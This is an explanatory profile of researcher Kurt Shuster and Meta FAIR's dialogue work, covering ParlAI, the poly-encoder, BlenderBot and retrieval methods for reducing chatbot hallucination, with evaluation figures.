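# Kurt Shuster: career and research in Meta's dialogue group

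## Who is Kurt Shuster, and what is publicly known of his career?

Kurt Shuster is an engineer and researcher who worked on chatbots at Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a fundamental research laboratory that later became part of Meta AI. His indexed papers date from 2018 to 2023. He is first author of the paper on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. He is also first author of a 2021 paper on retrieval, which means fetching relevant text for a model before it writes its reply.

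Both lines of work concern whether people can trust what a chatbot tells them. A language model can produce fluent sentences that are false or unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. A chatbot can also insult its users, contradict itself or lose track of which speaker it is supposed to be. FAIR's dialogue group was working on all of these faults before chatbots became a mass product, and much of its code and data is public. All of Shuster's indexed papers have co-authors, so the views in them are not his alone. Two short speaker profiles come closest to stating his own aims.

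### Education and post at FAIR

Shuster studied computer science at Cornell University, where he earned a B.A. and a Master of Engineering, according to his speaker profile on Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. The profile lists him as a research engineer at FAIR. No source consulted gives the date he joined, but his earliest indexed paper is from July 2018, so he was working with FAIR's researchers by that summer.

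Industrial laboratories commonly divide technical staff into research scientists, who propose and publish ideas, and research engineers, who write the software, assemble the data and run the training. In practice, the roles overlap. Alexander H. Miller, another Cornell computer science graduate, also started at the company as a research engineer. According to his biography at MLconf, a machine-learning conference, he worked on new model designs as well as software. He later managed other research engineers.

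Shuster's record also mixes research and software. He is first author of nine papers, a position that in this field usually goes to the person who did most of the work. The three projects he pins to his GitHub profile are software: ParlAI, the group's framework for training and testing dialogue models; the code for *Talk the Walk*, an experiment on finding one's way around New York City through conversation; and Mephisto, a set of tools for managing tasks that researchers assign to paid online workers.

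### What the group was trying to build

Most working chatbots of the time had a narrow job. Software Engineering Daily's *SED 1118 Transcript* (2020) opens with the usual ones, which were first-contact customer support, sales and troubleshooting. Open-domain dialogue, which is conversation on any subject, is harder to judge because a chat about music or dogs has no end point comparable to solving a customer's problem.

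FAIR's researchers therefore relied on a measure they called engagingness, which is human judges' rating of how much they would like to keep talking to a chatbot. The judges are mostly crowdworkers, who are paid per task to write or judge conversations, often through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Crowdworkers also wrote many of the conversations used to train the models. The group also often uses the term grounding, which means making a reply depend on outside material, such as a document or a picture, as well as on the conversation so far.

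Shuster led an early project, *Image-Chat* (Shuster, Humeau and colleagues, 2020), which collected 202,000 conversations about as many photographs. Each speaker played a role with an emotional mood or style from a list of 215. The researchers then tried several ways of combining an image-processing network with a text-processing one. Judges preferred the best model's replies to human replies 47.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

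That is a strong result for engagingness, but it doesn't show whether the model's replies were true. This matters less when the conversation is about a photograph, because the judge can check the replies against it. But if the conversation is about a tennis player's career, a judge who knows nothing about tennis may well prefer a confident made-up answer to a dull correct one.

In a second profile at Underline, written in the first person, Shuster says that his work generally revolves around grounding on external information, such as knowledge and images, "to improve engagingness". The profile that lists his education adds the aim of making conversational agents knowledgeable. The two aims overlap, since a chatbot that knows something about a subject is more engaging to talk to. They are still different, and the retrieval work covered both, with judges assessing whether a reply was accurate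 as well as whether they liked it.

### ParlAI

ParlAI (pronounced "par-lay") is an open-source Python framework. Miller, Feng and colleagues introduced it in *ParlAI* (2017) because dialogue datasets came in many formats, and researchers who wanted to compare two models on several datasets had to write new code for each one. The first release put more than 20 tasks behind one interface. By the time of the last README, the code's introductory document, it included over 100 datasets.

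The design treats everything as a conversation in a "world", where two or more "agents" take turns observing the last message and then acting, usually by replying. A dataset is represented by a "teacher", an agent that supplies lines from the data along with the right answers. Models are also agents, as are people typing on Mechanical Turk or Facebook Messenger. Because agents are interchangeable, a researcher can train a model on one dataset, test it on another by changing a name in a command, and then have crowdworkers judge the same model.

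A shared framework with downloadable models is useful for research on reliability because it lets outsiders rerun comparisons between chatbots. A claim that one chatbot invents fewer facts than another means little unless both took the same test, though a shared framework can't ensure that the test is a good one.

Facebook Research's *facebookresearch/ParlAI*, the project's README, lists Shuster as one of 14 maintainers and as "the current Tech Lead", the person with overall technical responsibility for the code. He did not start ParlAI or co-write its 2017 paper. Of that paper's eight authors, only Jason Weston is still a maintainer, and the README lists the other seven as former contributors. The README is undated, but its installation advice mentions PyTorch 2.0.0, released in March 2023, and the code last changed in November 2023, so Shuster still had the title in the project's final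 year of development. GitHub now marks ParlAI as an archive, which means that people can read and copy the code but the project no longer accepts changes.

### Papers and co-authors

The fullest list of his publications is in dblp, a computer science bibliography, under *Kurt Shuster 0001*. The number distinguishes him from another Kurt Shuster listed there, who works at Charles River Analytics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and had no part in the work described here.

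As of July 2024, the list had 43 entries. Fifteen are conference versions of papers that also appear as preprints, some under a new title, leaving 28 distinct works. Eight of these first appeared in 2022, about twice as many as in a typical earlier year. Shuster is first author of nine, with one or two in each year from 2018 to 2022.

Jason Weston, a FAIR researcher who helped found ParlAI, co-authored 25 of the 28 papers. His name comes last on most of these, the position that usually marks the senior author. Because he and Shuster published together so often, it is seldom possible to tell from the papers alone which ideas were Shuster's.

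Arthur Szlam, also of FAIR, shares eight papers with Shuster, including studies of characters in a role-playing game, of group chats and of models that confuse themselves with the person they are talking to. Stephen Roller, an engineer who helped build ParlAI, shares seven. He was first author of the first BlenderBot paper, in which the group tried to combine several conversational skills in one model. Jing Xu, who shares five, worked on learning from feedback. She is second author of the BlenderBot 3 paper and first author of its 2023 sequel on learning from conversations with the public. Shuster is listed last on that sequel, after Weston, which may mean that he had moved into a supervising role by then.

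The group included more people than these four. Y-Lan Boureau, for example, has co-written as many papers with Shuster as Szlam has, and Emily Dinan has co-written as many with him as Roller has.

### The 2020 position paper

In June 2020, two months after the first BlenderBot, 16 members of the laboratory published *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020). They described the qualities that a good conversational agent needs, the parts that researchers had already built, and the "gaping holes" that remained. They acknowledged that their view was biased because they focused mostly on their own group's work.

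The paper concentrates on three properties of an agent and discusses how to measure success at each. An agent should keep learning after its release, whereas an ordinary model stops learning when its training ends and slowly goes out of date. It should also provide engaging content and be well-behaved, which includes avoiding offensive or otherwise harmful replies.

These goals can conflict. A chatbot that learns from everyone who talks to it will also learn from people who want to corrupt it. One that refuses every risky subject is safe but tedious. Training a system to be engaging makes it say what people enjoy, which does not in itself make it truthful. Much of what Shuster and his co-authors published over the next three years seems to be an attempt to achieve two of these goals at once, with models that search the internet so that they are both interesting and correct, and training methods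 that use examples of bad replies without making the good ones worse.

It is impossible to say how much of the statement is Shuster's own. The author list begins with Roller, Boureau and Weston, who are marked with asterisks, and the other 13 names, including his, follow in alphabetical order.

### OPT and OPT-IML

Weston is listed as an author on all but three of the 28 works. One of the three, from December 2022, proposes a method for transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned on one task for another. The other two are part of Meta's effort to build large general-purpose language models, which have uses besides dialogue.

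OPT, short for Open Pre-trained Transformer, is a family of language models that Meta released to researchers in May 2022. "Pre-trained" means that the models had learned to predict text in general before anyone adapted them to a particular job, and a transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all modern language models. The release was meant to be open because outside researchers could study few models of that size at the time, as the companies that owned them mostly gave access only through a paid service. OPT-IML followed in December 2022. IML stands for instruction meta-learning, which here meant training OPT further on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, so that it would follow instructions for tasks it had not seen.

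Shuster's role in OPT and OPT-IML is hard to determine. He is 14th of 19 authors on OPT, but most of that list is alphabetical, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. He is seventh of 18 on OPT-IML, whose list is not alphabetical, which suggests that he contributed something of substance but doesn't show what. OPT is linked to the dialogue work by four authors (Shuster, Roller, Moya Chen and Naman Goyal) it shares with the BlenderBot 3 paper, which came out three months later.

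### After Meta

The latest new papers dblp lists for Shuster are two preprints from June 2023, both about making research chatbots available to the public. He is also an author of a 2024 conference paper, but it appears to be the published version of an October 2022 preprint, so it doesn't show where he was working in 2024.

Exceeds AI, a service that automatically summarizes programmers' activity, reports that in December 2025 Shuster changed a default setting for the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the small units a model reads, in the tinker-cookbook, a public collection of examples from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. It also reports that in February 2026 he contributed to copies of vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models efficiently. One change let users adapt the output layer of the Qwen3 model by training a small set of extra weights.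 The other concerned quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely. Exceeds AI also credits the tokenizer change with faster and better replies, but it gives no measurements to support this claim.

Some of this suggests that Shuster has worked at Thinking Machines Lab. The summary lists John Schulman as co-author of the December change, and Schulman was the company's chief scientist when it publicly launched in February 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, also names Roller and Sam Shleifer, two of Shuster's co-authors on OPT, among the staff. She mentions other recruits from Meta without naming them. The article does not mention Shuster, but it names fewer than ten of the 29 employees, so his absence means little.

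None of this proves that Shuster has worked for Thinking Machines Lab. In *Contributing*, the company invites additions and bug fixes to the cookbook, and programmers can submit them without working there. No source consulted names Shuster's employer after Meta.

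## How did the group build a chatbot that combines several skills?

Between October 2018 and October 2020, FAIR's dialogue group moved from datasets that each trained a model in one conversational skill to BlenderBot, a chatbot that combined several. Eight papers cover this work. Shuster was first or joint first author of six and a later-listed author of the other two, which introduced BlendedSkillTalk and the first BlenderBot.

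### Talking about pictures

Datasets for image captioning mostly held flat descriptions such as "a man playing a guitar", which people would rarely say to a friend looking at the same picture. For *Engaging Image Captioning via Personality*, Shuster, Humeau and three colleagues (2018) gave crowdworkers a photograph and one of 215 personality traits, such as "sweet" or "skeptical", and asked for a comment that someone else would find engaging. They collected 241,858 comments. Judges preferred comments with a personality to plain captions, also written by people, 64.5% of the time.

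The best model almost matched people, winning 49.5% of comparisons with human comments. It used retrieval, scoring the comments in its training data and returning the best match. The best generative model, which wrote its own comments word by word, won only 20.7%. The group closed that gap in 2020.

The next project, *Image-Chat*, extended single comments into short conversations. Shuster was the first of four authors. For each photograph, the researchers picked two styles at random, one per speaker. A crowdworker saw the picture with an existing comment and replied in the assigned style. For a third turn, a worker saw both comments and continued as if they had written the first. The speakers therefore never chatted live, and the dialogues average two comments each. In a check on part of the data, other workers judged that 92.8% of the comments clearly fitted the picture and 83.1% clearly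 fitted the style.

The model that judges preferred to humans 47.7% of the time was also a retrieval model, which chose from about 356,000 human-written comments. Judges were comparing a comment someone had written for the picture with one the model had selected, which someone had written for a different picture. On the opening comment, judges preferred the model 49.4% of the time, too close to half to show a preference. Over all three turns, the model's small deficit was statistically significant.

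The dataset's conversations rarely move beyond what the picture shows, according to *Building Multimodal AI Chatbots* (2023), so chatbots learned only a narrow kind of conversation from it. Feng, Sun and colleagues later gathered 1.08 million real conversations on 4,184 topics for *MMDialog* (2022), to train chatbots that can also reply with pictures.

### Talking about facts

In the group's 2020 position paper, Roller and colleagues argued that a knowledgeable chatbot should be able to bring facts into ordinary conversation, as well as complete practical tasks and answer questions. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018) introduced a dataset for this skill. Shuster was third of six authors and shared first authorship with Emily Dinan and Stephen Roller.

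The researchers paired crowdworkers and gave them different roles. The "apprentice" played a curious learner who wanted to discuss a topic in depth, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger. The "wizard" played the expert and could see passages that a search program had fetched from Wikipedia, using the topic and the last two turns as queries. The wizard selected the sentence that seemed most useful, or chose to use none, and then wrote a reply without simply repeating the source. This produced 22,311 dialogues on 1,365 topics.

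Because the data link replies to their source sentences, a model can learn both which fact to choose and how to work it into a conversation. The link also made the dataset useful later for measuring hallucination.

People then chatted with the trained models and rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. On topics that also appeared in the training data, human partners scored 4.13 and the retrieval model with access to Wikipedia scored 3.43. The generative model scored 2.92 with Wikipedia and 2.11 without it. Wikipedia made no significant difference to the retrieval model's rating, probably because that model could only repeat sentences from the training conversations, and many of those sentences already contained facts.

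The human partners also shared less wording with the Wikipedia article on these topics than any of the models did, yet people liked them best, so repeating more of the article evidently does not make a better conversation partner.

### The poly-encoder

Retrieval models had to search a large set of possible replies while someone waited. There were two common ways to score each candidate. A bi-encoder turns the conversation and the candidate into separate vectors (lists of numbers) and compares them. It is fast because it can compute the candidates' vectors in advance, but it represents the conversation the same way for every candidate. A cross-encoder processes the conversation and a candidate together, so every word in one can affect how it represents the other. This is more accurate, but the whole network has to run again for every candidate.

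Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, proposed a compromise. Shuster was second of four authors and joint first author with Samuel Humeau. The method has five steps:

1. One transformer converts every candidate reply into a single vector, and the system stores these vectors before any conversation begins.
2. When a message arrives, a second transformer reads the conversation once and produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word): h₁, …, h_N.
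3. The model has *m* further vectors, called codes, which it learned in training. Each code cᵢ produces a weighted average of the token vectors, with weights softmax(cᵢ·h₁, …, cᵢ·h_N). The dot product cᵢ·h₁ measures how well two vectors match, and softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to one. The conversation now has *m* summaries.
4. For each candidate, the model averages the *m* summaries in the same way, giving more weight to those that match the candidate's vector. This yields one vector for the conversation as it bears on that reply.
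5. The candidate's score is the dot product of this vector with its own. The highest score wins.

Only the last two steps depend on the candidate, and they need little arithmetic. They also let the model emphasize different parts of a conversation for different replies, which a bi-encoder can't do.

The accuracy figures below are for ConvAI2, a dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers get to know each other while playing a "persona" described in a few sentences such as "I like dogs". Each model had to pick the real next reply from 20 candidates. The times are for one reply on a graphics processor.

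| Model | Correct choices | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 84.8% | 19 ms | 22 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 16 codes | 86.3% | 18 ms | 38 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 64 codes | 86.5% | 23 ms | 46 ms |
| Poly-encoder, 360 codes | 86.8% | 57 ms | 88 ms |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | 2,600 ms | about 266,000 ms (estimated) |

With 360 codes, the poly-encoder closed about two-thirds of the accuracy gap and still answered in under a tenth of a second, while the cross-encoder would have needed more than four minutes.

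The choice of training text mattered even more. All the models in the table had first trained on Reddit discussions. When Humeau and colleagues started from BERT, a Google model trained on books and Wikipedia, the bi-encoder fell to 81.7% and the cross-encoder to 84.8%. The bi-encoder, the simplest design, therefore did as well with Reddit training as the cross-encoder, which needs the most computation, did without it.

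### Twelve tasks in one model

In *The Dialogue Dodecathlon* (2019), Shuster, Ju and four colleagues tested whether one model could learn many skills at once. Shuster was the first author. The team combined 12 existing datasets into a collection called dodecaDialogue, which included ConvAI2, Wizard of Wikipedia, Image-Chat, film scripts, Twitter and Reddit discussions, technical support for the Ubuntu operating system, and conversations from LIGHT, the group's fantasy role-playing game. The model generated its replies and could take a picture, a passage of text and the conversation so far as input.

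The researchers evaluated the chatbot mainly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the words of the real reply, so lower is better. A single model for all 12 tasks averaged 19.1, while twelve copies, each tuned to one task, averaged 17.1. Combining the tasks didn't hurt performance on ConvAI2, but it raised perplexity on Ubuntu support from 17.3 to 23.3. When the researchers left one dataset out of training and tested the model on it, the results were worse for all 12, so skills learned from the other datasets carried over only in part.

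Doing well on 12 separate tests also doesn't show that a model can move between skills within one conversation. Someone may mention a sick dog, ask about the breed and then want to hear about the other speaker's pets.

### BlendedSkillTalk

Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020), with Shuster as third of five authors, addressed this problem in *Can You Put it All Together* with a dataset called BlendedSkillTalk. The dataset combines three skills: talking about oneself, as in ConvAI2; using knowledge, as in Wizard of Wikipedia; and showing empathy, as in EmpatheticDialogues, where one speaker describes an emotional situation and the other responds.

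In each conversation, two crowdworkers talked, each with a short persona. One of them, the "guided" speaker, also saw three suggested replies on each turn, each from a model that had learned a different skill. The speaker could use, change or ignore the suggestions, and used one about a fifth of the time. The suggestions were meant to keep people from settling into one kind of talk. The dataset has about 6,800 conversations. Other workers labelled more than 700 of them using four kinds of talk, two of which were personal, and over 70% of the labelled conversations showed at least three kinds.

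The project also revealed a problem with simply pooling old datasets. Only the ConvAI2 conversations came with personas, so a model could learn to make small talk about itself whenever it was given one. In tests on BlendedSkillTalk, where every speaker has a persona, a retrieval model took 64.4% of its replies from ConvAI2 and only 11.3% from Wizard of Wikipedia. After Smith and colleagues added a persona and a topic to every training conversation that lacked them, ConvAI2's share fell to 38.9% and Wizard of Wikipedia's rose to 29.4%.

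People who chatted with the models rated the single-skill versions between 2.6 and 3.0 out of 5 overall. A model trained on all three skills and then on BlendedSkillTalk scored 3.6. A larger system, which used a classifier to choose among three specialist models on each turn, scored 3.5. The margins of error were 0.2 to 0.3, so the results suggest that combining skills helps but don't show which method is best.

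### BlenderBot and the comparison with Meena

The group released BlenderBot in April 2020. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (Roller, Dinan and colleagues, 2020) describes versions with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Shuster was the ninth of twelve authors. The models first learned to predict 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then trained on BlendedSkillTalk and the three datasets it drew on.

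This second stage also made the models less offensive. When the smallest model continued Reddit discussions, a safety classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies before this stage and 9.5% after.

At first, judges still preferred retrieval, choosing a small retrieval model over the smallest generative one by 67% to 33%. Much of the generative models' weakness came from how they generated text. They used beam search, which extends several likely sentences at once, keeps the best, and tends to produce short, dull replies. When Roller and colleagues forced the 2.7-billion-parameter model to write at least 20 tokens, judges preferred its replies to those of the unrestricted version by 83% to 17%. The model itself was the same, so engagingness scores partly reflect the length of replies.

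BlenderBot's main rival was Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. Google had published some of Meena's conversations but not the model, so FAIR's researchers used a method that needs only transcripts. Crowdworkers compared two complete conversations side by side, one with each chatbot. They chose the best BlenderBot model 75% of the time when asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and 65% of the time when asked which speaker sounded more human. Both results were statistically significant.

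The comparison was not quite even because Meena's partners were company employees who knew which model they were talking to and sometimes wrote "Hi Meena!", while BlenderBot's were crowdworkers. All the conversations were short, and neither question covered whether the chatbot's statements were true.

Roller and colleagues did not think they were close to solving open-domain conversation. They reported that their models lacked deep knowledge when someone questioned them closely, kept to simple language and overused certain phrases. They tried penalizing overused phrases in training and having the models retrieve text before writing, but their initial experiments were inconclusive.

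A conversation in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) shows another kind of failure. A tester offers to teach a Blender chatbot to make lentil soup and starts with two cups of lentils. The chatbot says it would love to learn, asks the tester for a favourite recipe, and twice says it has never had lentil soup. When the tester finally asks whether it wants the recipe, it says no. Most of its replies would pass as friendly small talk on their own, but it never follows the tester's explanation of the recipe.

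### Pictures and safety in BlenderBot

In October 2020 the group combined its earlier work on images with its text chatbot. For *Multi-Modal Open-Domain Dialogue*, Shuster, Smith and colleagues (2020) started from the 2.7-billion-parameter model that had been trained only on Reddit. They connected it to an existing network that detects objects in images, trained it on captions, and then trained it on Image-Chat together with BlenderBot's four text datasets. Shuster was listed first of the four authors and shared first authorship.

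The new model kept its predecessor's ability to chat without pictures. Crowdworkers rated both models 4.7 out of 5 on average for engagingness, and judges preferred the new model to Meena by 63% to 37%.

It is less clear how much the pictures themselves helped. A version trained only on the four text datasets had a perplexity of 23.1 on Image-Chat. Adding Image-Chat's text and style labels, without the pictures, reduced this to 13.2, and adding the pictures reduced it only to 12.4, so most of the gain came from learning how people write in that dataset. Pictures helped more with opening comments, where there was no earlier conversation to go on, reducing perplexity from 16.0 to 13.5.

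Image-Chat also created a safety problem, because some of its styles, such as "critical", encourage unpleasant remarks. Shuster and colleagues checked the model's replies in different styles for toxic language and gender bias, and tuned it to reduce both. The group took no such steps against gender bias in the first BlenderBot, although it had already had some success controlling how many gendered words a model uses.

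The researchers concluded that these changes did not make the model less engaging. In conversations without pictures, judges split 50–50 between the ordinary version and one with the gender-bias treatment. Judges preferred the original text-only BlenderBot to the treated version by 57% to 43%, but with somewhat more than 100 ratings per comparison, the difference was not statistically significant. A test of this size could have detected a large loss of appeal but might have missed a modest one.

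## How did the group try to stop chatbots inventing facts?

The first BlenderBot could not look anything up. It drew its facts from its parameters, which it had learned by predicting the next word. That training rewards plausible continuations and stores facts only as a by-product. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) compare the result to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. A model may retain the general form of a footballer's biography, with a birth year and some teams, but lose the actual year and teams and fill in likely ones instead.

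Making a model larger doesn't stop it from inventing facts. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) give an example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. When asked about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, it described a former Go champion with several awards. Cho pointed out the false statements.

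The group's main remedy was to have the model fetch relevant text before replying. Five papers from April 2021 to March 2022 deal with invented facts or the related problem of a model confusing itself with its conversation partner. Shuster is first author of three and second author of the other two.

### Retrieving, ranking and replying

The April 2021 paper tested this remedy mainly on Wizard of Wikipedia, the dataset in which an "apprentice" chats with a "wizard" who can look things up. In one conversation, the apprentice calls the footballer Thierry Henry an all-time favourite and asks what the wizard thinks of him. Without retrieval, BART, a Facebook language model with 400 million parameters, answered that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. Henry is French and was born in 1977. BART's training text included Wikipedia, so it probably contained the correct facts.

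A system with retrieval first uses a retriever, here a bi-encoder, to compare the conversation with 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. For the Henry conversation, the retriever should return a handful of passages about his life and career.

A ranker can then score these passages again. The researchers used the poly-encoder, which compares a passage with the conversation more closely than the retriever does, and combined the two scores. A passage that mentions Henry in a list of match results should rank below one about his career. Several versions of the system skip this step.

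Finally, a generator reads the passages along with the conversation and writes the reply. In a version called RAG-Token (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation), BART predicts the next word separately for each passage, and the system takes a weighted average:

P(next word) = Σ P(passage | conversation) × P(next word | conversation, passage, words so far)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. The first factor comes from the retriever's score, so the passages it scores highest count most. Because that score is part of the formula, training the system on good replies also trains the retriever. At first, the retriever had been trained only on question answering. On topics absent from the conversation data, the sentence that the human wizard had used appeared in its top five passages only 11.1% of the time. After joint training, the figure was 33.7%.

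RAG-Token's reply gave Henry's correct birth year and described him as a French coach and former player. Another version, FiD-RAG (short for "fusion-in-decoder"), uses the same trained retriever, but its generator draws on all the passages at once. Its reply described Henry as the manager of the French club Monaco. This matched the group's copy of Wikipedia, but Henry had since left the job.

### Knowledge F1

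F1, a common automatic score for a chatbot's reply, measures how many words it shares with the reply a person wrote. But two friendly replies can share many words without containing any facts, so Shuster and colleagues introduced Knowledge F1, which compares the model's reply with the source sentence the human wizard chose.

Suppose the wizard chose the eight-word sentence "Henry played professional football for Monaco and Arsenal", and the model gave the six-word reply "I agree, he played for Arsenal". The sentence and the reply share the three words "played", "for" and "Arsenal".

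- Precision, the share of the reply's words that match, is 3/6 = 0.5.
- Recall, the share of the source's words that appear in the reply, is 3/8 = 0.375.
- Knowledge F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 0.375 / (0.5 + 0.375) ≈ 0.43.

If the model had named Chelsea, a club Henry never played for, two words would still match and the score would be 0.29. Knowledge F1 therefore measures how much a reply uses relevant material, but not whether the reply is true.

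On familiar topics, retrieval raised BART's ordinary F1 only from 21.0 to 22.5 on a scale of 100, but it raised Knowledge F1 from 17.7 to 26.0. The human wizards' replies scored only 35.9 on Knowledge F1, because people rephrase what they read. Across the nine systems in the human evaluation, Knowledge F1 correlated with judged hallucination at –0.95 and ordinary F1 at –0.55, so Knowledge F1 is a useful substitute when human judges are too expensive.

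### What the judges found

Researchers from the laboratory judged 100 replies from each system, all on topics absent from the training conversations. They saw the human wizard's reply and its source, along with the retrieved passage most similar to the model's reply. They marked a reply as knowledgeable if some of it was informative and correct, and as a hallucination if some of it was false or mixed up, so a reply could be both.

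| System | Passages | Knowledgeable | Hallucination | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | none | 34.1% | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The best system cut hallucination from about two-thirds of replies to about one in twelve. Its retriever usually missed the exact sentence the wizard had used, but Wikipedia tends to have more than one usable fact about a subject.

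FiD-RAG's hallucination rate more than doubled when it received 25 passages instead of five, probably because it had more facts to mix up. RAG-Sequence, which writes a whole reply from each passage before combining the results, hallucinated less than RAG-Token, which can switch between passages from word to word.

Retrieval also helped with unfamiliar subjects. When the researchers moved from familiar topics to new ones, plain BART's Knowledge F1 fell by 14%, compared with 8% for a RAG system with a ranker.

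The researchers concluded that making replies more factual did not seem to make the chatbots worse at conversation. But all eight retrieval systems in the study scored below plain BART on engagingness, so retrieval probably made replies somewhat less engaging. FiD-RAG's drop from 85.5% to 78.0% could, on its own, be chance in a sample of 100. The researchers attributed the slight drops to replies that stuck too closely to the retrieved text.

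### Searching the internet

A stored copy of Wikipedia goes out of date, as the Monaco reply showed. In July 2021, Komeili and colleagues replaced it with a live search engine. One model reads the conversation and writes a search query, Microsoft's Bing returns pages, and a second model reads five of them and writes the reply.

The researchers collected Wizard of the Internet to train both models. It contains 9,633 conversations in which one speaker, the wizard, could use a search engine. The wizards searched on about 85% of their turns, and their queries gave the first model examples to imitate. Wikipedia accounted for less than a tenth of the searches in the part of the data the researchers analysed.

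Crowdworkers then chatted with two versions of BART, one with search and one without, and marked about 750 replies from each. They marked 46.5% of the replies from the version with search as knowledgeable, against 38.6% for the other, and 81.4% as engaging, against 69.9%. They marked 5.3% as factually incorrect, against 7.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

BART without retrieval was wrong only 7.1% of the time here, although researchers had found hallucinations in 68.2% of its replies three months earlier. The conversations and training data were different, but the change of judges probably explains more of the gap. The researchers had a source in front of them, while the crowdworkers marked replies as they chatted and may have missed many errors.

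Komeili and colleagues also published some of the system's failures:

- **Misreading a good source.** The model credited Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow". The two had collaborated, but on other songs.
- **Writing a poor query.** In a conversation about a venue called Elsewhere, it left the name out of its search.
- **Choosing the wrong knowledge.** It attributed a research paper to the authors of a related one.
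- **Ignoring what it found.** It sometimes gave a generic reply even when it had the right information.

Websites can also be wrong or biased, and the system had no means of checking them.

### BlenderBot 2

Facebook released BlenderBot 2 on 16 July 2021. Its project page, ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, lists the internet search paper among the papers behind the system. Weston and Shuster described the system in a company blog post, according to InfoQ's *Facebook Open-Sources BlenderBot 2.0 Chatbot* (2021).

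That post, Facebook AI Research's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021), explains that the first BlenderBot still placed the American football player Tom Brady at the New England Patriots, though he had since won a Super Bowl with Tampa Bay. The new chatbot could search for such news and had a long-term memory. An extra module wrote short notes on what people said, stored them separately for each person, and made them available in later conversations.

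In the company's tests, hallucinations fell from 9.1% for the first BlenderBot to 3.0% for the later version. Facebook AI Research acknowledged that the later version still sometimes hallucinated and contradicted itself, and that it did not learn from its mistakes.

Outside researchers were more critical. Lee, Shim and colleagues (2022), in *There is no rose without a thorn*, identified nine types of limitation from a user's point of view. They also objected that the data collection gave crowdworkers unclear guidelines and had no process for checking information from the internet. A model trained on such data can learn to repeat a web page accurately even when the page is wrong.

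### Writing the knowledge first

The retrieval systems had to find the relevant fact in several documents and turn it into conversation in a single step. When this went wrong, they combined parts of different documents into a false statement or gave a generic reply. In *Reason first, then respond*, Adolphs, Shuster and colleagues (2021) separated the two tasks. Their method, K2R ("knowledge to response"), first generates the fact to be used, then generates a reply based on that fact and the conversation.

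Expert judges rated 100 replies from each system on new Wizard of Wikipedia topics. They found hallucinations in 16% of replies from ordinary retrieval and 7% from K2R, and rated the two systems' replies knowledgeable almost equally often. But they found only 53% of K2R's replies engaging, compared with 66% for ordinary retrieval and 52% for plain BART.

Plain BART scored lowest on engagingness in these figures, although in April it had scored higher than every retrieval system under the same definitions. Ratings from samples of this size are evidently too unstable to settle whether retrieval makes a chatbot less engaging.

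K2R can also combine a system good at answering questions with one good at conversation. On a set of real Google queries, a retrieval chatbot included the right answer in 13.8% of its replies. When a question-answering model supplied the fact, K2R included the right answer in up to 46.3%.

Because the intermediate fact is ordinary text, researchers can see whether an error began there or in the reply. They can also change the fact. In a conversation about huskies, Adolphs and colleagues inserted the claim that companies like Starbucks use the dogs to deliver hot drinks in the Arctic, and the model told its partner that Starbucks used them as delivery dogs. The second step makes replies faithful to the fact it receives, so whether they are true depends on the first step.

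### SeeKeR

In *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (2022), Shuster, Komeili and colleagues combined search with K2R. Their system, SeeKeR, uses the same model three times for each reply. The model writes a search query, copies the most relevant text from the retrieved pages, and uses that text to write a reply. Special markers in the input indicate which step to perform.

Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each of three chatbots of similar size and marked about 800 replies from each:

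| Chatbot | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 36.2% | 9.1% | 78.7% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 27.9% | 4.2% | 83.5% |
| SeeKeR | 46.5% | 3.9% | 90.4% |

SeeKeR's gains in knowledge and engagingness over the next-best chatbot were statistically significant, but its reduction in errors was not. It used many more facts than BlenderBot 2 without making more errors. BlenderBot 2 gave knowledgeable replies less often than its predecessor, so some of its improvement in accuracy may have come from making fewer factual claims. However, its errors fell much more steeply than its knowledgeable replies did.

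In a second test, the researchers asked models to continue a sentence about recent developments on each of 100 subjects in the news in January 2022. This time, the judges could search the internet to check the answers. They found false information in 58% of the completions by a 1.5-billion-parameter version of SeeKeR, compared with 73% for GPT-2, the model it was built from, and 62% for the far larger GPT-3. GPT-3's completions included true information more often than SeeKeR's (58% against 43%) but mentioned recent events less often (4% against 15%). A version of SeeKeR trained on both conversation and general text did best, with false information in 42% of its completions.

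These error rates are much higher than the 3.9% in conversation. The news test was harder and mostly used smaller models, but the results also suggest, again, that people find more errors when they can check.

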